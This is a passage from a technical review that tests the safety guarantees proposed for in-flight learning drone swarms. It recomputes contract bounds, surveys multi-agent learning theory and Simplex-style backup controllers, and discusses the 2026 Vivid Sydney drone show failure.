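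The argument requires coordination updates to recover some of the reward lost to drift. Suppose drift lowers the reward by at most d in each coordination cycle, and each update then reduces the accumulated loss to a fraction ρ of its previous value. After many cycles the loss settles at or below d/(1 − ρ). This bound is 2d if each update recovers half of the loss, and 100d if each recovers 1%. If the updates recover nothing, the loss can grow by d in every cycle and reach 750d by the end of a 25-minute search. One of the 22 contracts concerns the quality of updates, but it only requires that no update lowers the reward by more than a small amount, so a swarm could lose that amount 750 times without violating the contract.

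The theory of two-timescale stochastic approximation deals with this kind of recovery. It covers pairs of noisy learning processes that depend on each other, a fast one with a large step size and a slow one with a small step size. *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025) credits it to Ermoliev (1983) and Borkar (1997). The slow process changes so little while the fast one adapts that the fast one settles near the value that suits the slow one's current state. The slow process can then update as if the fast one had already settled.

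Classical results let the step sizes shrink over time, with the ratio of slow to fast going to zero. A swarm that has to keep adapting needs constant steps, which is one of Bychkov's reasons for not relying on the theory. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, have since covered that case for two processes. With a fast step α and a slow step β, the average squared error of both settles at a level proportional to

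α + β²/α²

The β/α inside the square is drift divided by recovery, the same ratio as d/(1 − ρ). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the two terms are equal. Reducing β further would shrink only the second term, and Lamouri and colleagues prove that the first cannot be avoided in general. Their analysis allows the noise to depend on the current parameters, which suits a swarm whose policy determines what data it collects.

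In the swarm, the Hebbian weights are the slow process even though they update most often, because speed in this theory means how quickly a process settles. The only guaranteed pull on the weights is the decay term, and with Bychkov's parameters its time constant is about 22 minutes, nearly the whole search. The coordination policy would therefore have to settle much faster than the weights drift. Lamouri and colleagues assume that each process is always pulled towards a single equilibrium, with a strength at least proportional to its distance from that equilibrium. Nobody has shown that the coordination policy has this property, and policies trained by reinforcement learning often lack it.

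### The contract robustness margin

Meta-learning can change the rules that the lower levels follow, and so could break the contracts. To prevent this, Bychkov defines the contract robustness margin as the distance from the current meta-parameters θ to the nearest ones that break contract k:

m_k(θ) = min ‖θ′ − θ‖ over all θ′ that break contract k

A meta-update must be shorter than the smallest margin, which is the distance from the current parameters to the nearest point that violates a contract. Every contract then still holds after the update, and each margin shrinks by at most the update's length. Unlike the theorems on lost reward, this one does not require a horizon or a reference process.

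If a contract's condition is linear, its margin is the slack divided by the length of the coefficient vector. For example, suppose two settings p and q must satisfy 3p + 4q ≤ 10 and both are now 1. The slack is 10 − 7 = 3, the length of the vector (3, 4) is 5, and the margin is 3/5 = 0.6.

An update of length 0.5 is therefore allowed, but it may leave a margin of only 0.1, which is too small for another update of 0.5. The theorem guarantees only that the margin stays positive after one update. A single calculation before take-off could cover all 75 meta-updates of a search only if the first margin exceeded 75 times the largest update. Otherwise the swarm has to recompute the margin for each update. Bychkov suggests lowering the learning rate as the margin shrinks. If each update is at most half the current margin, the margin never reaches zero, though learning may almost stop near the limit.

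For a nonlinear contract, Bychkov proposes numerical approximation. A computer can search for the nearest failing parameters, but if it finds some at a distance of 0.8, this proves only that the margin is at most 0.8. An update that relied on this figure would be unsafe if the search had missed a closer failure. The engineer needs a lower limit on the margin. If the function in the contract has a known Lipschitz constant, the margin is at least the slack divided by that constant. In the linear example this gives the exact answer, 0.6. With a constant ten times too large it gives 0.06, and the swarm learns ten times more slowly than it safely could.

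Some of the contracts are hard to check even for one set of parameters. The limit on policy updates must hold in every state, so checking it means searching a state space with hundreds of dimensions. The definition also treats a contract as a condition on the meta-parameters alone, but the drones' weights change 1,000 times between meta-updates. Those changes can shift the boundary without changing the recorded margin.

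### Thirty drones that learn at once

The March analysis has a single coordination policy. In the July description, each drone updates its own policy πᵢ, so the drones on the middle level are also learning against one another.

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of how this can fail. Three agents measure the same quantity with noise. Each multiplies its own measurement by a gain K, and the team uses the average of the three results. The best gain for one agent depends on the other two:

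K₁ = 2 − (2/3)·(K₂ + K₃)

The best solution is a gain of K = 6/7 for all three agents. If they all start at 0 and jump to their best responses simultaneously, their gains go to 2, then to −0.67, 2.89 and −1.85. Each agent corrects the whole team's error alone, so together they overshoot, and the error grows by a third each round. If they take turns instead, the gains converge.

A clamp on how far each gain can move per round limits the oscillation but does not stop it. With a clamp of 0.1, the three agents' gains climb from 0 to about 0.8 and then jump between 0.8 and 0.9 forever. The gains converge if each agent moves only halfway towards its best response. By the same calculation, thirty agents converge only if each moves less than about a tenth of the way.

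Nekoei and colleagues prove that when agents learn in turn, the team's performance always converges, though perhaps only to a point where no agent can improve it by changing alone. However, learning in turn is slow. If one of thirty drones learned in each 2 s cycle, every drone would have 25 turns in a search. As a compromise, they let one agent learn quickly while the others learn slowly, and rotate the fast role. This beat both simultaneous learning and learning in turn on most of the 12 cooperative tasks they tested.

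Another approach limits each policy update. For a single learner, a standard result says that the reward rises by at least the estimated gain minus a penalty proportional to the square of the policy change. Small enough steps therefore always help. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, extend this to N agents that learn simultaneously. The gain for each agent is at least

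[ΣU − 2Nγξα/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

where ΣU is the estimated gain from all the agents' changes, α now stands for the sum of those changes in total variation, and ξ is the most by which one action can be better or worse than the policy's average. If thirty drones all change by the same amount, α is thirty times one drone's change, and N multiplies the penalty by thirty again.

The penalty is now proportional to α rather than α². Since ΣU can be at most 2ξα, the penalty exceeds any possible gain, however small the step, once γ is above 1/(N + 1), or about 0.03 for thirty drones. The theorem can bound how much an update worsens performance, but at the usual γ of 0.99 it can never certify an improvement. The experiments are more useful to an engineer. Sun and colleagues found that the best limit on updates depends strongly on the number of agents, so a setting tuned for ten drones may be wrong for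 thirty.

Both they and Bychkov use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a set range, PPO stops rewarding further change for that sample. Bychkov proposes to verify the contract on policy updates by reading this range from the settings. But PPO doesn't pull the ratio back into the range, and updates for other samples can push it further out because they change the same network.

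*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO on Atari games and simulated robots. As the networks' internal features degraded, PPO's clipping stopped limiting how far each update moved the policy, and performance collapsed in three of six games and three of four robot tasks. Changing data made this worse, and in a learning swarm the embeddings keep changing. A better check would measure how much each update changed the policy and reject updates that changed it too much, though it could cover only a sample of states.

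A swarm can also limit the total change in its parameters. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) divides a single allowance for change among the agents, so that those with more to gain may change more and some may not change at all. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) summarises a method in which the agents update one after another in random order, each accounting for the changes made before its own. Both methods require the drones to exchange messages before they learn, which may be impossible for a swarm with poor radio links.

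Without such messages, the guarantees take effect slowly. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies agents that all learn continuously, each seeing the shared state and its own costs. The theory requires that when one agent changes its policy alone, its gain approximately matches the change in a score common to all agents. It then bounds how much an agent could still gain by such a change, averaged over T steps. Apart from fixed error terms, the bound shrinks as T^(−2/15), or as T^(−1/4) if the agents freeze their policies while they collect data. Halving it takes about 180 times as many steps without freezing and 16 times as many with it. Without freezing, a 25-minute search would have to last 75 hours to halve the bound.

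## What the contract bounds say with realistic parameters

The proofs behind these limits on lost reward have gaps, but the formulas could still guide an engineer if they gave sensible numbers. Bychkov supplies parameters for swarms of 10, 30 and 100 drones. Some are common settings from the literature and others are estimates, and nobody has measured them on a real swarm.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
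| Δ, largest weight step per 20 ms tick (the clamp) | 0.0001 |
| L_φ, from weights to embeddings | 5 |
| L_π, from embeddings to policy | 3 |
| L_G, for the graph network | 4 |
| ε, error of the encoder that computes the embeddings | 0.05 |
| R, largest reward per step | 1 |
| H, effective horizon | 10 |
| γ, discount factor | 0.99 |
| η₃, meta-learning rate | 0.00001 |

### The totals for three swarm sizes

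With these values the coordination term becomes

2·H·R·L_π·(L_G·√N·100·L_φ·Δ + ε) = 60·(0.2·√N + 0.05)

The term for a single weight step is 2·L_π·L_φ·Δ/(1 − γ) = 0.3. Each meta-learning update changes the Hebbian rule by at most 2·η₃, and the changed rule acts on the weights for 1,000 ticks, so the meta-learning term is 2·H·R·L_π·L_φ·2·η₃·1,000 = 6.

| | 10 drones | 30 drones | 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
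| Single weight step | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coordination | 40.9 | 68.8 | 123.0 |
| Meta-learning | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Total | 47.2 | 75.1 | 129.3 |
| Coordination as a share of the total | 87% | 92% | 95% |

These are Bychkov's published totals. Without intermediate rounding, the total for 30 drones is 75.0.

### Larger than any possible loss

If the reward per step is between −1 and 1, the total reward over ten steps is between −10 and 10, so two policies can differ by at most 20. The smallest of the three bounds is 47.2, so all three are vacuous, meaning they are true but rule nothing out.

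The first problem is that the formula implies a policy change greater than 1, the maximum possible total variation. One weight step changes the policy by at most 3·5·0.0001 = 0.0015 in total variation, which grows to 0.15 over the 100 ticks of a coordination cycle. The graph network multiplies this by 4, to 0.6, and the factor √10 for ten drones raises it to 1.9. The encoder error adds 0.15, for a total of 2.05. The total is 3.4 for 30 drones and 6.2 for 100.

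Changing the horizon H does not help, because H multiplies both the bound and the largest possible loss. With the usual horizon of 100 for γ = 0.99, the coordination term for ten drones is 409 and the largest possible loss is 200. Bychkov recommends frequent meta-updates because they shorten the effective horizon. With one every 2 s, H would be 1 and the total for 30 drones would fall from 75 to 7.2, but the largest possible loss would fall to 2.

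Accounting correctly for the horizon makes the bounds weaker. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) bounds the loss from a change of κ per step by κ/(1 − γ)², for rewards between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 5, half of the largest possible total of 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 10,000·κ and the largest possible total is 100, so the bound is vacuous for any κ above 0.01.

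The same thing happens elsewhere in reinforcement learning. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies learning with a recovery controller that can step in, bounds a quantity that cannot exceed 1, but the bound contains the term 1/(1 − γ), which is always above 1. One remedy it suggests is to evaluate the learned policy periodically by itself instead of relying on the bound.

### Does a larger swarm lose less?

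Bychkov also reports the loss relative to the best possible reward, which appears to fall with swarm size, from 47% for 10 drones to 25% for 30 and 13% for 100. Bychkov attributes the fall to statistical averaging in larger swarms, but the formula contains no averaging.

The percentages fall because the denominator grows. Bychkov uses H·N·R for the best possible reward, which gives 100, 300 and 1,000 and assumes each drone can earn 1 per step. The numerator, however, uses R = 1 for the whole swarm. If thirty drones can together earn 30 per step, R in the numerator must also be 30, and the gradient of the value function must grow in proportion.

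| Drones | Bound | Bychkov's best reward | Reported loss | Loss with the same reward in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.2 | 100 | 47% | 472% |
| 30 | 75.1 | 300 | 25% | 751% |
| 100 | 129.3 | 1,000 | 13% | 1,293% |

The corrected percentages rise with swarm size, and all exceed 200%, which is the most a swarm could lose by going from the best possible reward to the worst.

In the July description, Bychkov gives a gap of about 0.5%, for typical values, between a swarm with fixed parameters and one that learns. The description does not show the calculation, which an engineer would need to see before using the figure, and it may define the gap differently than in March.

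### How slowly would the swarm have to learn?

The formulas can also be solved backwards, starting from an acceptable loss. For ten drones they reduce to

total = 382,000·Δ + 60·ε + 600,000·η₃

With the published parameters, the total is 38.2 + 3 + 6 = 47.2. The best possible reward is 10, so an engineer who accepts a 10% loss needs a total of at most 1. The encoder error alone contributes 3, so no clamp can meet the target, even one that stops the weights from moving.

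Suppose the encoder becomes ten times more accurate (ε = 0.005), which costs 0.3, and the meta-learning rate falls thirtyfold, which costs 0.2. The weights may then use the remaining 0.5:

Δ = 0.5 / 382,000 ≈ 0.0000013

This limit is about 77 times smaller than the published clamp. Over the 75,000 ticks of a 25-minute search, a drone's weights could move by about 0.1 in total, while the permitted length of the weight vector is 71. With a perfect encoder and no meta-learning, they could move by 0.2. The limit would be even tighter for thirty drones, because the coordination term is larger.

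In a single-layer controller that outputs an acceleration in m/s², activity vectors have length at most 1, so moving the weights by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1 m/s². A drone that met an unexpected 1 m/s² of wind force at take-off could cancel only a tenth of it by landing. Under the published clamp, it could cancel all of it in 200 seconds.

Useful adaptation is often much faster than the tight clamp allows. In flights by Ren and colleagues, learning more than tripled a drone's peak speed in about 100 seconds. The tight clamp allows the parameters to move 0.007 in that time. Adapting only about 1% of a network, as in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, would not avoid this limit, because a clamp restricts the combined movement of the adapted parameters, however few there are.

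Hebbian controllers seem to need large weight changes too. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano, 2026) simulated walking and swimming robots whose weights start at random between −0.1 and 0.1. After each update, the system rescales every layer so that its largest weight has size 1. The first update therefore changes at least one weight by 0.9 or more. That change would take 3 minutes at the published clamp and nearly 4 hours at the tight one. Weight scales differ between networks, so this is only a rough comparison, but the gap is very large.

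In *FireFly-P* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots start with all weights at zero and build the whole controller while running, using a four-term rule much like Bychkov's. A rule trained on 8 directions of movement also let a legged robot move in 72 new ones. If its weights could change by only 0.1 in 25 minutes, a robot that starts from zero would have almost no controller.

Researchers who train policies have met the same conflict. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves that small enough updates improve a policy, but notes that the penalty recommended by the theory would make the steps very small. Its practical algorithm uses a looser limit instead. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that this algorithm is designed to take the largest step allowed, while the theory favors the smallest. The looser limit is reasonable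 for training in simulation, where a bad update wastes only computing time. A swarm that uses it in flight needs other evidence that its updates are safe.

### Checking the other numbers

Under the published clamp, a weight vector that starts at zero takes 710,000 ticks, or 3.9 hours, to reach a length of 71. During a 25-minute search it can move by 7.5 at most, so the contract on embedding error has to hold only within 7.5 of the starting weights. The clamp guarantees this without the decay term.

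To show that the decay term is necessary, Bychkov calculates that without it the weights would grow to 3.5 after 100 s, 35 after 1,000 s and 350 after 10,000 s. This calculation leaves out the clamp, which would limit the weights to at most 0.5, 5 and 50 at those times. Even after 10,000 s (2.8 hours), they would be below the limit of 70 that applies with decay.

Another example removes the clamp for 30 drones, which makes each step 21 times larger and raises the total to about 1,405. Bychkov gets 1,577 by multiplying the whole total by 21, although the encoder and meta-learning terms do not depend on the clamp. A third example lengthens the coordination cycle from 2 to 20 s. This cuts the effective horizon from 10 to 1, so by Bychkov's formulas the total falls to about 67 rather than growing tenfold, as Bychkov concludes.

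Bychkov describes s, the signal that speeds up or slows down Hebbian learning, as a sigmoid, which never exceeds 1, but then sets it to 1.5. The error doesn't show in the totals because of the clamp. With s = 1, the largest unclamped step is 14 times the clamp instead of 21, and the decay term's time constant is about 33 minutes instead of 22.

The sensitivity table for 30 drones also contains slips:

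| Doubled parameter | Total reported by Bychkov | Recomputed total |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp Δ | 143.9 | 141 |
| Horizon H | 143.9 | 150 |
| L_φ | 143.9 | 147 |
| L_π | 150.2 | 150 |
| Swarm size N | 97.2 | 102 |
| Meta-learning rate | 81.1 | 81 |

The figure of 143.9 comes from doubling the coordination term and leaving the other two terms unchanged. But doubling H or L_φ also doubles the meta-learning term, and doubling the clamp does not double the encoder's share of the coordination term.

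### What an engineer can still use

These slips hardly change how the parameters rank by their effect on the total. Doubling the clamp, the horizon or either Lipschitz constant nearly doubles the total, while doubling the meta-learning rate adds only 8%. An engineer tightening a design would therefore do better to work on the link from weights to policy before the meta-learning rate.

The formulas also show why larger swarms may be harder to coordinate while they learn. Each drone is affected by the drift of all the others, so the coordination term grows with √N. Bychkov sensibly concludes that large swarms should limit the number of neighbours each drone takes input from. It is unknown whether the reward lost by a real swarm also grows with √N.

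The order can mislead when a parameter also changes the horizon. The longer coordination cycle lowered the total from 75 to 67 even though the embeddings could drift ten times as far between updates. The implied policy change, which rises from 3.4 to 33, is a better guide because it does not depend on the horizon.

The theorem gives a useful limit on embedding drift, 5·100·0.0001 = 0.05 per coordination cycle. It does not show how drift of that size affects the drones, but an engineer can test this by shifting the embeddings by up to 0.05 in simulation and checking whether the drones still divide the search area properly.

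### Tightening the chain

Reducing the Lipschitz constants tightens the contract bounds most, because the constants multiply one another. The simplest way to calculate a neural network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), this takes little compute and gives a guaranteed upper bound, but the result is usually loose. Estimates from sampled gradients are tighter but not guaranteed, because the samples may miss the steepest point.

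*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) calculates certified constants that hold only within a given distance of one input. Inside a small region, many of the network's units behave almost linearly, which rules out the worst cases. For a random 30-layer network, multiplying the layers' norms gave a bound of 30 billion, while the gradient at the centre of the region was 0.0015. As the region shrank, the certified constants approached that gradient. The gain was more modest on a trained network that recognises handwritten digits, where the local constants certified tolerance to input changes about six times larger, on average, than the product of norms did.

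This suits the swarm because the clamp keeps each drone's weights within 0.01 of their starting point during a coordination cycle. The encoder takes those weights as input, so the method could apply if the encoder is an ordinary feedforward network. Each drone would have to recalculate the constant as its weights changed, which a fast variant of the method makes plausible. The method does not yet cover graph networks. A calculated constant could also turn out to be larger than 5, since Bychkov's values are assumptions.

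If each drone listens to only k others, √k replaces √N. With six neighbours, the total is 38.7 for any swarm size, compared with 129.3 for 100 drones that all listen to one another. But a drone that hears fewer neighbours also knows less. In *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, Anand and Karmarkar (2026) study a coordinator that sees only k of n identical agents. They prove that the coordinator and the agents can learn policies where neither side could gain more than roughly 1/√k by changing its policy alone, and they support this with simulations of robot teams. In their model the reward is an average over the agents, so its maximum does not grow with the swarm.

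That guarantee has the same weakness with realistic numbers. The earlier work *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the leading factor of such a bound:

(r/(1 − γ)²)·√((n − k + 1)/(2nk))

where r is the largest reward. With r = 1, γ = 0.99, 30 agents and k = 6, it comes to about 2,600, while the largest possible total reward is 100. Even with k = 30 it is 236. The theory supports limiting neighbours as a direction, but it cannot tell an engineer whether six is enough.

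The third approach is to stop assuming that all 100 weight steps in a cycle point the same way, since independent random steps would add up to the length of only about 10. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found this kind of random walk in networks trained with Oja's rule, a Hebbian rule with built-in stabilisation. Long after the network had learned its task, its weights kept drifting among equally good solutions. The drift rate grew with the amount of irrelevant variation in the input and with the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate cut it to an eighth.

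The analysis assumes that learning has converged and that the data come from an unchanging source. A drone that has just met a stronger wind satisfies neither condition, and its learning steps probably do point in similar directions. The random-walk figure therefore applies to the steady parts of a flight, and even there the drift will sometimes exceed it because it is a typical value.

Engineers can also design the learning rule so that the weights settle. Dittrich and colleagues counted a simulated run as settled if its later weight changes were at least 10% smaller than its early ones, which is a lenient test. When the weights changed 20 times a second, 21% of runs settled, rising to 93% when the rule used neuron activity averaged over 20 steps. With one update a second, nearly all runs settled, with or without averaging. On a simulated running robot, slower updates combined with averaging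 also earned more reward than fast ones (7,394 against 6,385). Interrupting the updates hurt the fast-changing controller badly and the settled one only slightly, so a swarm might learn quickly for a short time and then tighten its clamp.

The table shows how each change would affect the total for 30 drones at the published clamp. The last column replaces the faulty horizon factor 2H in the coordination and meta-learning terms with the correct H·(H + 1). The best possible reward is 10, and the largest possible loss is 20.

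| Change | Total by Bychkov's formulas | Total with the correct horizon factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 411 |
| Six neighbours | 38.7 | 211 |
| Steps that partly cancel (10 instead of 100) | 15.9 | 86 |
| L_φ and L_π both six times smaller | 2.5 | 13.7 |
| All three, with ε = 0.005 and η₃ thirty times smaller | 0.15 | 0.76 |

With everything combined, the limit on lost reward is below 8% of the best possible reward, and the weights can still move by 7.5 during a search. However, the sixfold reduction comes from a digit-recognition network, and the smaller L_π requires a policy that chooses fairly randomly. The calculation also still relies on the assumed reference process and on a swarm that started out near-optimal.

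## Backup controllers and protected safety functions

Contracts give weak guarantees unless the swarm hardly learns at all. Runtime assurance avoids this problem because it does not rely on the learned controller for safety. The learned controller flies the drone most of the time, while a monitor checks how close the drone is to a limit. If the drone gets too close, a switch hands control to a simpler backup that engineers verified before take-off. Unlike a safety filter, which alters a command as little as possible, the backup replaces it. The safety proof covers only the monitor, the switch and the backup, so it stays valid however the learned controller changes.

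US Air Force F-16s already carry a backup controller, an autopilot that takes over when a crash into the ground is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back to the pilot. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the runtime assurance standard F3269, includes it as an example in which the pilot is the untrusted part.

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended it to systems with several interacting controllers.

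### When to switch

The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep the drone safe from then on. The drone has to switch while it is still in this set, which can be well before it breaks a safety limit. Two searchers 1.5 m apart still meet the 1 m minimum separation. But if they are closing at 4 m/s and can each brake at 3 m/s², the gap will shrink by 1.33 m before they stop closing, and they have only 0.5 m to spare.

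The monitor therefore has to predict. Let T be the reaction time, from the sensor reading to the moment the backup's command takes effect. The learned controller is still flying during T, and since it may issue any command, the monitor has to assume the worst one. For two drones that can each accelerate or brake at B, the worst case is that both accelerate towards each other. Starting from a closing speed s, they close by sT + BT² and reach a closing speed of s + 2BT, from which braking takes (s + 2BT)²/(4B). With the minimum separation D, the monitor must trigger no later than at a distance of

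D + s²/(4B) + 2sT + 2BT²

The term 2sT is twice the distance the drones would cover at constant speed, because they also have to shed the speed they gain. For drones closing at 4 m/s, with B = 3 m/s² and no allowance for model error:

| Reaction time | Latest distance at which the monitor must trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 2.4 m |
| 0.05 s | 2.7 m |
| 0.1 s | 3.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.8 m |
| 1 s | 16.3 m |

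A monitor that predicts more accurately can trigger later. F3269 allows it to check the learned controller's command as well as the drone's motion, so it needs to assume the worst only about the neighbouring drone. Triggering too early can also cause harm. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary corrections and even destabilise a system that was safe.

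If a learning controller keeps learning while the backup flies the drone, it adapts to errors that its own commands cannot influence, and it may perform worse when it takes over again. Pausing the learning avoids this.

The backup usually does not learn, which is a weakness in the conditions that learning is meant for. O'Connell and colleagues found that in strong wind, a conventional controller had about two and a half times the mean tracking error of their adaptive one. A drone that switched from the adaptive controller to the conventional one in that wind would fly less accurately just after the monitor had detected danger. Designers therefore have to calculate the recoverable set using the backup's tracking error in the worst wind, and make the lanes wide enough for that error.

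The publication record of *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) also summarises two designs with less rigid backups. One, for self-driving vehicles, has an adaptive backup controller and updates its model when conditions change. The other, Black-Box Simplex, uses checks during operation instead of verifying the backup in advance. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

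### A backup on every drone

A swarm without a central controller needs a switching rule that each drone can apply by itself. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give every drone its own monitor and backup, which use only the states of the drone and its neighbours. For each pair of drones a distance d apart they use the same braking-distance barrier as Wang and colleagues, which for equal braking limits is

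h = √(4B(d − D)) − s

Each drone checks h at intervals of η seconds and switches to its backup if

h < η·r

where r is the fastest rate at which h could fall, given the current state. It returns to the learned controller when h exceeds m·η·r for every neighbour, with m greater than 1, so that it doesn't switch back and forth. The backup picks the command that raises the barrier values fastest, from among those that satisfy the drone's half of every pairwise constraint.

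The proof shows step by step that a swarm that starts in the recoverable set stays in it. If a drone is using its learned controller, its latest check has ruled out leaving the set before the next check. If both drones in a pair are using their backups, their halves of the constraint together keep the pair recoverable. If only one is using its backup, the other's check covers the pair, because it allowed for the worst command from either drone.

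Mehmood and colleagues assume that drones sense their neighbours exactly and all decide at the same instant, though they note that the second assumption can be relaxed. The argument also has two gaps, one of which is small and easy to repair. The rate r is how fast h falls at the start of the interval, but h falls faster as the drones speed up. In their flocking simulation, B is 5 m/s², D is 2 m and η is 0.1 s. Two drones 3.25 m apart and closing at 3.33 m/s are at the threshold, so neither switches. If both accelerate towards each other for 0.1 s, they are 2.87 m apart but need to be 2.94 m apart. The distance formula above would have made them switch at 3.32 m.

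The other, more serious gap is that the constraints from several neighbours can conflict, a problem safety filters share. Suppose three search drones are in a line, each able to accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s². A hovers, B flies towards it at 2 m/s, and C follows B at 4 m/s, with 1.34 m between A and B and between B and C. Two drones closing at 2 m/s need a gap of 1.33 m to stay at least 1 m apart, so A and B can recover as a pair, and so can B and C. A and C are also far enough apart to recover. But B must brake almost as hard as it can to stay 1 m from A, and speed up almost as hard as it can to stay 1 m from C. The swarm meets the theorem's starting condition, yet no set of commands keeps it safe. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that every drone always has an admissible command.

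In a simulation, fifteen drones followed simple flocking rules for 50 s, starting from random positions. Without backups, several pairs came closer than 2 m before the flock settled at about 40 s. With backups and the same starting positions, all pairs stayed more than 2 m apart and the flock settled at about 18 s. On average, the drones spent 2.47% of the time on their backups, a little over a second each. In another simulation, four ground rovers had waypoints that put them on collision courses, and the backups kept them apart. The untrusted controllers in both tests used fixed rules, so the results don't show how well the method works with controllers that learn. Tests on real vehicles were left for future work.

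### When the whole swarm falls back

Braking as a backup can put a drone in its neighbour's path when they fly in formation. Suppose searchers fly in single file at 4 m/s with gaps of 2 m, and the leader brakes at 3 m/s² to avoid a tree. If the next drone reacts 0.1 s later and brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 0.4 m. If a drained battery limits its braking to 2 m/s², it needs a further 1.33 m to stop and ends up 0.27 m from the leader. The barrier gives little warning because the closing speed is zero until the leader brakes. It also relies on the leader accelerating away from its follower, which the tree prevents.

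Engineers could assign neighbouring drones different escape manoeuvres, so that one climbs while the next descends. The backup's verification would then have to cover the downwash on any drone that ends up below another.

A shared cause, such as a gust front or the loss of satellite positioning, is likely to make many drones switch to their backup controllers at once. Losing satellite positioning can also disable a backup that returns to base or holds position, because both require a position fix. A drone can make a level descent using only its orientation and height, but it drifts with the wind on the way down. A descent from 30 m at 1.5 m/s takes 20 s. Search drones in 1.60 m lanes have 0.6 m to spare, and a difference of 0.03 m/s in their drift uses that up during the descent. To keep them apart, a backup would need sensors that measure the distance between drones without satellites.

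An uncertain position can be as dangerous as a missing one. Duracz and colleagues describe a drone that is equally likely to be in either of two distant places, one just south of a no-fly zone and the other just north of another. Turning away from one zone could take it into the other. Their monitor requests more data, such as an extra photograph or a satellite fix, when the position is uncertain, and raises an alert if it lacks the resources to get any. Their example drone avoids the dilemma by using only the most likely position.

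### Frozen weights and behaviour trees

Some designs protect a safety function inside the learning system. In Bychkov's architecture, learning cannot change the weights that handle collision avoidance, the flight boundary and emergency return. The March analysis by Bychkov writes the contract as

y(x, w(t)) = y(x, w(0)) for every dangerous state x

where y is the safety output and w(t) are the weights at time t. The response to a given dangerous state must stay what it was at take-off.

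Protecting a safety function from in-flight learning requires freezing every weight between the sensors and the safety output, not just those at the output. Suppose the braking command is 2z, where 2 is a frozen weight and z is the activity of a neuron that reads a distance sensor through a weight that learning can still change. If learning halves that weight, the drone brakes half as hard.

Even an unchanged response may not prevent a collision, because the learned part determines which states the drone enters. Suppose the frozen response is to brake at 3 m/s² once an obstacle is 3 m away, and the drone must stay 1 m from it. This works at speeds up to 3.5 m/s. Learning raised the peak speed of the drone flown by Ren and colleagues from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s. With the frozen response, a drone stops in 0.67 m from 2.0 m/s, but from 7.3 m/s it needs 8.9 m and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The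 contract holds in both cases, because the drone would have braked the same way at that speed and distance at takeoff.

Bychkov's July description adds a behaviour tree, which chooses actions by checking its branches in a fixed order. The safety branch comes first, so the mission branch runs only if there is no emergency, and learned policies have no access to the safety actions. An emergency signal must trigger the response within one tick. Bychkov concludes that safety is unconditional and holds even if learning diverges or communication fails.

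This conclusion depends on the emergency signal arriving early enough for the safety response to work, and none of the contracts requires that. Bychkov proposes to verify the tree by reading its configuration file and by injecting a signal and timing the response. Both tests are worth doing, but neither shows that a real signal would arrive early enough. The tree's tick may also be long, because the tree belongs to the tactical layer, which has a cycle of 0.1 to 1 s. If the tree runs at that rate, the drones in the table above must trigger at distances between 3.2 and 16.3 m.

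Another contract sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero in the coordination policy, but it does not cover the Hebbian controller that flies each drone. The contract would come close to the Simplex switching rule if "unsafe" meant any action that leads to a state from which the frozen response cannot recover, but Bychkov does not define it that way.

When a drone has no communication or satellite positioning, its fallback also reverses the usual roles, because the Hebbian controller keeps learning and serves as part of the backup, alongside a basic behaviour tree. The frozen responses that remain include the flight boundary and the return to base, which both require the drone to know its position.

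### The Sydney drone show

On 25 May 2026, 89 drones came down during a light show at the Vivid Sydney festival that was designed for about 1,000. According to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour*, 83 fell into the water around Cockle Bay and six landed on a boardwalk, with no reports of injuries. Light-show drones normally fly programmed routes, and nothing suggests that these were learning, but their fallback had to handle the same problems that a learning swarm's would.

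The only account of the cause comes from the operator, Skymagic, which blamed an unforeseen change in the radio environment after take-off. Skymagic said the change made some drones' positions inaccurate, and those drones then started failsafe landings. City Hub's *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program* reports that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) opened an investigation. The ATSB does not appear to have published a finding by early December 2026, and the source of the radio change remains unclear.

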